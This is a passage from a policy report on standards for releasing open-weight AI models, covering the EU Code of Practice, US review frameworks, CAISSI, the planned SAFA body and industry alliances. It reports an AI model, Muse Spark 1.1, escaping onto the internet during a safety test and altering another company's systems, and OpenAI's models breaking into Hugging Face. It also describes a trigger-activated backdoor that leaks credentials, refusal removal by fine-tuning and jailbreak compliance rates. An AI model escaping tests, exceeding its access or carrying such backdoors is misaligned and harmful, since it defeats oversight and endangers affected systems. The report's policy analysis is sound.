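A safety margin reduces the number of dangerous models that pass. The standard would need a pass mark of about 48 to give a model whose true score is 55, the ceiling, only a 5% chance of passing. But the models that scored 50 and 55 in the earlier table would then fail, although the ceiling was meant to allow them. The European Code requires a safety margin but does not specify its size, so each developer must decide how to make this trade-off.

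Rejecting a safe model deprives clinics, start-ups and defenders such as Hugging Face of the benefits of running it themselves. This loss usually lasts only until the developer runs better tests or defences improve, and hosted access can provide some of the benefits in the meantime. A dangerous release, however, is permanent. This difference justifies caution with models near the ceiling, but not heavy testing of the many models far below it.

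### Who decides what risk is acceptable

AI companies currently mostly decide for themselves where to draw the line. At OpenAI, an internal safety group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision. Under the European Code, developers write and justify their own criteria, and must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision. Özcan and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes develop the thresholds.

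Evaluators are the right people to establish what a model can do, but they have no special authority to decide how much added risk of an epidemic is acceptable in exchange for cheaper software. Developers are also badly placed to decide this, because they gain from a release while strangers bear most of the danger. For risks of mass death, elected governments have the best claim to set the limit, after hearing from people who would lose useful models as well as from those who fear an attack. Below that limit, developers could reasonably decide whether to release a model by applying a marginal rule. But people in every country can download the weights, so a government that sets a high limit also accepts the risk on behalf of people who never elected it.

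## What have governments put in place while formal standards are missing?

The EU, the United States and Britain have set no numerical limit on how much dangerous help an open-weight model may give. The EU comes closest to a release rule, with a Code of Practice under which a developer must judge a model's most serious risks acceptable before putting it on the market. The American government has a voluntary review for advanced models, but officials reportedly excluded open-weight models when they finished the rules in August 2026. Safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere have mostly worked on how to test models.

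### The European bridge

The AI Act puts binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models. It leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published".

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. They started at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The process still took about a quarter of the time that ISO allows for a standard.

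The Code gives a developer less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. A developer that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance but doesn't get that presumption. A developer that does neither has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Its main steps work differently when a developer plans to publish the weights:

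| Step | What the developer must do | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write down how it will assess and limit serious risks | It needs to plan for users it will never see |
| Identification | Consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Modified copies add new ways for harm to come about |
| Analysis | Test the model, drawing out as much ability as a realistic attacker could | A realistic attacker can fine-tune the model, so evaluators should too |
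| Acceptance | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable under its own criteria | After publication it can't reverse the decision |
| Safety measures | Use safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning | Trained refusals don't qualify, because attackers remove them cheaply |
| Security | Protect the weights from theft | Protection matters only until publication |
| Reporting | Give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release | The office may receive the full report after people have downloaded the weights |
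| Incidents | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer may never hear of them |

The requirement on safety measures is the most demanding one for open weights. If the AI Office enforces it as written, a developer has to show that the risk is acceptable even without the model's refusals. The Code also lists withholding the weights at first while gradually widening access as a possible safety measure. The Code is the only one of these government instruments that names a staged release of weights as a way to meet a legal duty.

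The reporting step is weaker. A developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim one and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. This delay does little harm with a hosted model, because the developer can still restrict access if the office finds a mistake. But an open-weight developer could publish its model three weeks before sending the full report, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In any case, the AI Office doesn't approve releases in advance.

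### When the open-source exemption applies

The AI Act places fewer duties on some open-weight developers. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. Qualifying developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or imposes extra terms on companies with very many users.

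The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1, one of the most discussed open-weight models of 2025, therefore probably fell outside the presumption.

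The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify this. The decision would affect the release only if the Commission made it before publication, but a developer that expects to stay below the threshold has no duty to announce its plans.

Most people who modify open models are also exempt from a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The threshold is reasonable for a hospital that adapts a model to its records, but it means the Code can require tests only from the original developer.

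### Who signed

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Several of them publish weights, so open-weight developers evidently can sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

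Although Meta refused to sign, it still has to show that it assesses and limits systemic risk, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. But Meta may present its evidence in its own format, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare its release decisions with Google's.

The interim measures may have to last for years. The delayed standards from CEN and CENELEC cover only high-risk systems. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would need a separate request from the European Commission, followed by drafting and votes. The tests for these models are also less settled than those for hiring software.

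### The American review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, asking developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says these models are selected using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

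A separate clause rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly over its longer review period. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. An open-weight model would in effect be released in stages, first to the government, then to defenders and finally to everyone else.

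US officials finished their framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking powers by their August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) and went through it with staff from the largest AI companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

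Other outlets confirmed the exemption. Two people told Reuters that the government wouldn't put open-weight models through the tests (The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*), and three told POLITICO the same (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). All of these people spoke anonymously about a text the public can't read, so the existence of the exemption is much better established than its wording.

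The administration's stated reasons concern regulation in general. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials approved it, and that American open-source AI has a "tremendous role", according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The first remark is a fair complaint about detailed rules but a poor reason to exempt open weights from an existing voluntary test, because a test that went out of date that fast would be out of date for closed models too.

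Open-weight companies were divided over the exemption. Nolan reports that some expected it to help firms catch up with the leaders, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models with a kind of government approval. Some weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. A company trying to sell an open-weight model to a bank would have good reason to want the option of having it tested.

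### From exemption to possible inclusion

The position began to shift almost at once. At the 4 August meeting, officials also said they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

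That condition could leave the change with almost no effect. If "frontier-level" means equal to the best closed models, an open-weight model that stays four months behind never qualifies, however good at hacking it becomes. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability in January and 80 in May, when the best open-weight model reaches 60. The government would have tested the closed model in January because 60 was then the highest score. It would not test the open-weight model in May, although that model has the same ability and cannot be withdrawn after release. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of ability would avoid this problem.

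Officials kept the framework secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether the change had been made. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework. A coalition from the left and the right called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which also noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but nearly everything of substance was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

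An open-weight developer needs to know the definition of a covered model before training. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but the definition contains no test questions, and publishing it would not help attackers.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest case for including open-weight models in the US government's AI risk review. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, he cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out onto the internet during a safety test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. He argues that it makes no sense to test 1.1 and exempt 1.2, because Meta can switch off a closed model but not one whose weights it has published.

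Evaluators can strip out an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that such tests are pointless because users will strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output. This reply is weak, because a company that hosts a model can watch for such attempts and block them.

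MacCarthy also calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls or other measures. There is some evidence for this, as the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. But such an order can work only on a hosted model, so the government's informal power over a developer is weakest once the weights are released.

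### What has happened since

In the autumn, the administration put more emphasis on what Trump called "self-policing". On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the internal controls they promised during training and deployment, including controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and an internal team to check that the controls work. The companies also promised outside audits and board oversight.

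The companies later agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming their internal teams and hiring auditors, and 31 January 2027 for setting minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all published model weights, but none of the announced milestones is a condition for publishing them.

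Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to recommend how to oversee the technology. It has 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Incident reports would help officials learn from earlier releases, but they would arrive too late to stop the release of the model that caused the incident.

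Congress may go further. In August, five Democratic senators asked for a law that would make testing of the most advanced American models permanent, and a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency. Democrats won both houses in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI would take.

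### CAISSI and the measurement work

The obvious body to run American release tests is a small centre inside NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

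The centre, in its first form, wrote guidance that comes fairly close to a release standard. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which reached a second public draft in January 2025, asks developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure the risk, and confirm it is under control before deployment. The second draft added advice for open models and put more emphasis on marginal risk. The guidance is voluntary, and developers decide how much risk to accept.

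NIST also started a "zero drafts" project in 2025 to speed up formal standards. NIST staff use public comments to write a first draft and give it to a standards body, which can change it through its own procedure. Early topics included documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. A good first draft could save a committee months of drafting, though the committee would still have to vote. A testing standard could specify how a laboratory should run and report a test without defining what result should stop a release.

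The centre has also tested open-weight models after their release. In a 2025 evaluation, one of DeepSeek's R1 models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common trick for getting past refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. This result is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but it matters much less for a decision to publish weights, because fine-tuning removes refusals.

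Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, developed a newer benchmark called DualChem with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the results. The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctorates. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since a drug company and a poisoner might use the same process to make a substance. Earlier tests had concentrated on plainly harmful requests.

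Scale ran roughly 30 advanced models on the test. They typically got about 50% of the dual-use questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it. Contrary to Scale's expectations, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

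For open weights, the accuracy figures matter more than the refusals. But the best model's 67% is not enough to decide on a release without a comparison. The model adds little if a novice with a search engine scores 60%, but a great deal if the novice scores 15%. DualChem has no pass mark, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said policy decisions were for the government.

Scale kept the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and the benchmark came out at least 19 months later, after the centre's latest change of name. This single test in one field took over half the time ISO allows for a standard. Scale hopes to repeat the process in other fields, and the second test may well go faster.

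### The safety institutes and their joint tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done more public work on open weights than any other government body, including estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking and research on filtering training data. It has no legal power to see a model before release or to stop one, so its influence depends on developers' cooperation.

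Nine countries and the EU formed a network of safety institutes in November 2024. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested the same models together to see how closely their results agree.

They first tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in method changed the scores, as did techniques for making the model run more efficiently. Since scores varied even for a public model on fairly ordinary tests, results on pathogens may also be hard to compare.

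In the second exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages. People and a language model both judged the answers, and the model's reliability as a judge also varied. The members concluded that evaluators needed clearer instructions for human reviewers and better checks on the automated judge.

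A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. Because the science of testing agents was so new, the members treated the exercise mainly as a study of testing methods and put little emphasis on the models' scores.

None of these exercises simulated a release decision. Much of the testing used models that anyone could already download, and the members did not try to train them to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would. The network could usefully try this next with an older open-weight model, because a leak of the modified version would do little harm. If five institutes removed the safeguards from the same model and retrained it, and their scores differed by 15 points, a standard with a 5-point margin would be unworkable for now.

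### Which of these contain a release criterion

| Instrument | Issuer | Time to produce | Legal force | Covers open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | European Commission, with independent experts | About nine months | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Review framework under Order 14409 | White House and security agencies | Two months | Voluntary | Reportedly exempt in August 2026, with inclusion planned later |
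| White House Accord | White House and six companies | Not public | Voluntary | No separate rule among the announced commitments |
| Misuse-risk guidance | CAISSI's predecessor | Second draft six months after the first | Voluntary | Yes |
| DualChem | Scale AI and CAISSI | At least 19 months from the start of the partnership | None | It can test either kind of model |
| Joint tests | Network of safety institutes | A few months each | None | Yes, evaluators tested open-weight models |

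Only the European Code has a release criterion backed by law. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable may not go ahead, whether it plans to host the model or publish the weights. The criterion is incomplete because each developer decides what "acceptable" means. The American misuse guidance also leaves that decision to developers, and it is not backed by a legal duty.

The American review is faster than the others and could be the most powerful, since it gives government experts a month with a model before release. According to people briefed on it, however, the review lets the government examine a model but states no result that would block its release. Adding open-weight models would give officials early warning and defenders some time to prepare, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from publishing.

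The AI Office is best placed to complete a criterion soon. It receives every signatory's framework, including the limits each has set for help with biological weapons, so it can see how much they differ. It could start by publishing the range of limits without naming companies. If most developers already have similar limits, the Commission could adopt a common one in a revised Code without waiting for a harmonised standard.

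## What standards are companies and industry groups writing?

Two groups of companies are working on standards for advanced AI, and neither has published a rule on when a developer may release a model's weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to set standards for testing the most capable models before release. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than a hundred other organisations have focused on what businesses should do when they run open-weight models. Both groups can be accused of writing rules for their own benefit, because each approach suits the companies behind it.

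### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). The body would write tests for hacking, biological threats and deception by AI agents, and update them perhaps every quarter. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

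This comes closer to a release standard for open weights than anything else the large companies have suggested. Open and closed models from any country would need to pass, but only if they were "frontier" models, meaning those that reach certain scores on the body's benchmarks.

Hassabis also wants the body to update those benchmarks regularly as AI improves. If the qualifying score rose as the best closed models improved, dangerous open-weight models could go unreviewed, as they could under the American government's plan for "frontier-level" open models.

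Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. An AI body without a supervisor or compulsory membership would resemble FINRA mainly in being funded by the industry.

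The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. In late July, it still seemed possible that the industry and the administration would soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

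### What is known about the new body

On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had already linked his proposal to Amodei's call for slower development in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The public statements establish little more than that the companies were working together.

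Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its planned functions, which could affect open-weight releases in different ways:

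| Reported function | What it could mean for an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| Support outside organisations that test models before deployment | They could test the model with its refusals removed, if SAFA asks for this |
| Write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents | Reports would come too late for the model involved but could inform decisions about the next one |
| Define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments | Developers might have to state in advance which test result would stop a release |
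| Set qualifications for independent auditors | Auditors might have to know how to fine-tune a model as an attacker would |

The second column shows what SAFA could do, but nobody has reported that it plans to do any of these things. The working group was debating whether SAFA should test models itself, because some members doubted that the US government's testing centre had enough resources. The companies had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

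The companies seem to have been forced to go ahead without the government. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's summary of the report. The White House reportedly told them to find consensus in the industry first. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

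According to the same account, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, although its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to judge that capability. The group had not settled who could join or exactly what counts as a frontier model.

A new body might find it practical to leave these developers out at the start, since it could learn to run its tests on its founders' models. But the founders' strongest models are closed, so a mistake in testing them is easier to correct than a mistake in testing an open-weight model.

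SAFA's independence from its founders is another open question. The people considered as scientific advisers reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had reportedly not yet approached some of the people on its lists. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but a body that judges OpenAI's models would need a clear rule about advisers with ties to OpenAI.

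SAFA had no confirmed launch by early December 2026. Its three founders had promised under the White House Accord to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, so they may have to choose their auditors before SAFA has decided what qualifications auditors need.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the alliance's aim as an "open defense stack for agents", a shared set of security tools for AI systems that act on their own. The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week or so, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Members included Microsoft, Hugging Face, Cisco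 and Visa, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

The Alliance's first proposal was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is unrelated to SAFA. Organisations could use it to report confidentially that an AI agent had misbehaved, caused a security incident or nearly caused one. The Alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected and identify safeguards that kept failing. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the text for comment in August.

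SAFE could fill a gap for open-weight models, because developers rarely learn what happens to copies of their models. A hospital whose open-weight model leaked patient records could report the leak, and the Alliance could warn other hospitals using the same model. But criminals who use a model to write malware won't report it, so SAFE would collect much better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse. Researchers need evidence about both to judge how dangerous the next release would be.

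The Linux Foundation took over stewardship of the Alliance in September, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports. A neutral host makes it harder for one company to change the rules alone, but that company can still do much of the writing. Nvidia was still announcing the Alliance's main new product in December.

### Rules for the people who run the models

Microsoft and Nvidia have written a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models, intended for businesses that use them. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper sorts risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias, with 30 more specific types under these headings. The paper warns that a business running its own model may have to supply the filters and monitoring that a closed model's provider would normally supply.

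Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. To follow the paper, the bank would first check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. It would then filter requests and answers, restrict who can use the model, limit how many requests each person can make, and keep people in charge of important decisions. It would also watch for newly discovered weaknesses, because attackers may exploit them before the model can be retrained.

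Checking the signature matters because a tampered model can look normal. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When someone ran the model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's login credentials. Behavioural tests that don't include the trigger could easily miss such a backdoor.

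These measures would protect the bank and its customers, but they wouldn't stop someone who downloads the same model to work on a pathogen, because that person has no reason to install filters. Standards for deployers can make ordinary use much safer, but they can't replace a standard for publishing models.

One piece of the advice concerns publication, because a business can check a signature only if the developer signed the weights when releasing them. A release standard could immediately require signing, at almost no cost, without settling the harder arguments about dangerous abilities.

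### Model Risk Bench

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft, Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI and other Alliance members. According to IT之家's *助力 AI 管控：英伟达推出 Model Risk Bench 模型风险评估套件*, a business is meant to choose a model, assess its risks, train it further to reduce them, and then test whether the training worked. It can then run the improved model through Nvidia's deployment software.

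The second test is useful because businesses often add a safeguard without checking what it achieved. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has also built the Microsoft–Nvidia taxonomy into a public safety index of open and closed models. The index tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. A public ranking might encourage developers to ship models with better default behaviour.

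A developer could run the same tools before publishing weights, but a good result would be little evidence of how harmful the model's worst use could be. To support a release decision, the tools would need a further stage in which evaluators remove the added safeguards and measure what the model can then do. They would also need a limit above which the weights should not be published. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Nvidia describes Model Risk Bench as a way to assess and mitigate risk. That leaves the decision to publish with the developer.

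### OpenAI, Appia and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI also wants international standards. In September it asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI systems, according to Stan, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says that on 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

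That is an absolute threshold, and it would be very strict if applied to open weights. But OpenAI is concerned with AI far beyond human ability. A model could stay well below the first of these thresholds and still give a novice dangerous help with a virus. An international release standard would need separate limits for such abilities, which OpenAI's proposal doesn't include.

The Appia Foundation plans to turn standards into specifications that an assessor can check. For instance, a standard might require developers to "consider foreseeable misuse", and the specification could require them to remove the model's refusals, run a named test five times and report the highest score. Two assessors would then be much more likely to reach the same verdict. This would be valuable groundwork for conformity assessment, but existing formal standards contain no release limit for Appia to turn into a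 specification, so somebody would still have to choose the score at which a model can't be released.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, where the largest developers can already agree on safety methods. It publishes guidance on testing and managing risk but leaves release decisions to its members. SAFA's planners reportedly want a body that can do more to put standards into practice and perhaps take part in testing. A sceptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. SAFA could answer this criticism by publishing a limit that one of its own founders might fail to meet.

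### The charge of capture

In a set of proposals published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside AI companies, and that the government have power to block training or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the proposals regulatory capture, meaning that companies bend the rules for their industry to their own advantage. He said the measures were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

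The arithmetic supports him if every model needs the same test. Suppose the test costs $1 million, roughly the computing budget OpenAI assumed an attacker would have for gpt-oss. That adds 1% to the cost of a $100 million model and 50% to the cost of a $2 million one. A small company that makes 50 custom models for its customers would pay $50 million, while a large laboratory with a single model would pay $1 million.

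Hassabis proposes exempting weaker models, which would remove most of this burden. But his exemption depends on a model's scores, so a start-up that lightly customises a very capable open-weight model could find that its version counts as a frontier model and carries the same duties as a large laboratory's. A standard could let the start-up rely on the original developer's tests unless its changes were likely to increase a dangerous ability.

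The usual answer to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their guardrails. This is a good reason to test small models, but a cheap first check would be enough for most. A fund paid for by the largest companies could cover the expensive test for small developers whose models need it.

The more serious worry is who decides which models are covered. If SAFA leaves open-weight developers out of its first round, they will have no testing costs at first, but they may have no say in tests that later apply to them. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry. Customers might also treat a SAFA review as a mark of quality that open-weight models can't get. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset".

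A rule can also favour closed models without mentioning them. For example, open-weight developers cannot comply with a standard that requires them to monitor all use of their models, though any well-run hosted service can. Both kinds of model can meet a standard that limits how much dangerous help a model gives under a realistic attack. Hosted models may meet it more easily because their providers can block attackers, but that reflects a real difference in risk. Google and OpenAI have a reason to avoid monitoring requirements because they publish some weights themselves, but also a reason to favour them because they sell access to their strongest models.

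Some evidence suggests that the companies asking for rules are sincere. Anthropic delayed part of the training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have also pointed to their own pauses. These delays probably cost both companies money. Amodei is also asking for the government to have the power to block his own company's releases, which is hard to explain as simple self-interest. Even so, a sincere company can write a rule that ruins its competitors, and it may not realize that it has.

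### The same charge against the open-weight camp

Companies that favour open weights have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips and software to organisations that run models themselves, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, where many people download the weights. A standard that restricted publication could reduce its sales. Guidance for deployers on adding safeguards doesn't restrict publication, and it creates demand for tools that Nvidia and its partners supply. Much of this guidance is sound security advice, but it is also what one would expect a company in Nvidia's position to write.

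The fixed-cost argument also counts against rules that make deployers do all the checking. If 1,000 hospitals each spend $20,000 checking the same open-weight model, they spend $20 million in total, and the cost is hardest on the smallest ones. The developer could instead run a $1 million test once and share the results with all of them. Each hospital would still need to do some checks of its own, because each uses the model differently.

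Zuckerberg and Huang prefer to let each company take responsibility for the safety of its own products. This costs developers little and prevents a group of competitors from deciding what others may publish, but it also leaves each company to judge its own releases. If their opposition helped stop the White House order, one result is that SAFA's founders are now planning a body with no public supervisor, which would be easier for large companies to capture than the one Zuckerberg and Huang opposed.

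Both camps would be easier to trust if people with less to gain could vote on the rules. Hassabis's proposal included open-source representatives and independent experts on the board. SAFA could keep those seats and add others for hospitals, small developers and biosecurity specialists. It could also publish its definition of a frontier model before applying it. If the definition treats the founders' open-weight releases the same as their rivals', it will be much harder to accuse SAFA of capture.

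## Can an interim standard grow into a formal one?

An interim standard can grow into a formal one, and in three recent cases this took between 11 and 41 months. Those standards consist mainly of general duties, though, and none sets a numerical limit on the danger a product may pose. The duties in a release standard for open-weight models could become formal in the same way, but the tests would need updating every few months, so they belong in a separate document.

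### The faster documents

ISO and the IEC encourage their committees to publish intermediate documents on the way to a full standard. A committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) when the market urgently needs one, or a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing. An International Workshop Agreement comes from a workshop that any organisation can join. A committee can also adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. The 2026 rules of ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC (2026) set these conditions:

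| Document | Who has to agree | Time | Longest life |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS (ISO/IEC) | A simple majority of the participating members that vote | One 8-week ballot, with no set time for drafting | 6 years |
| Technical Specification (ISO/IEC) | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote | A proposal ballot of 8 to 12 weeks, drafting, then an 8-week ballot | No limit |
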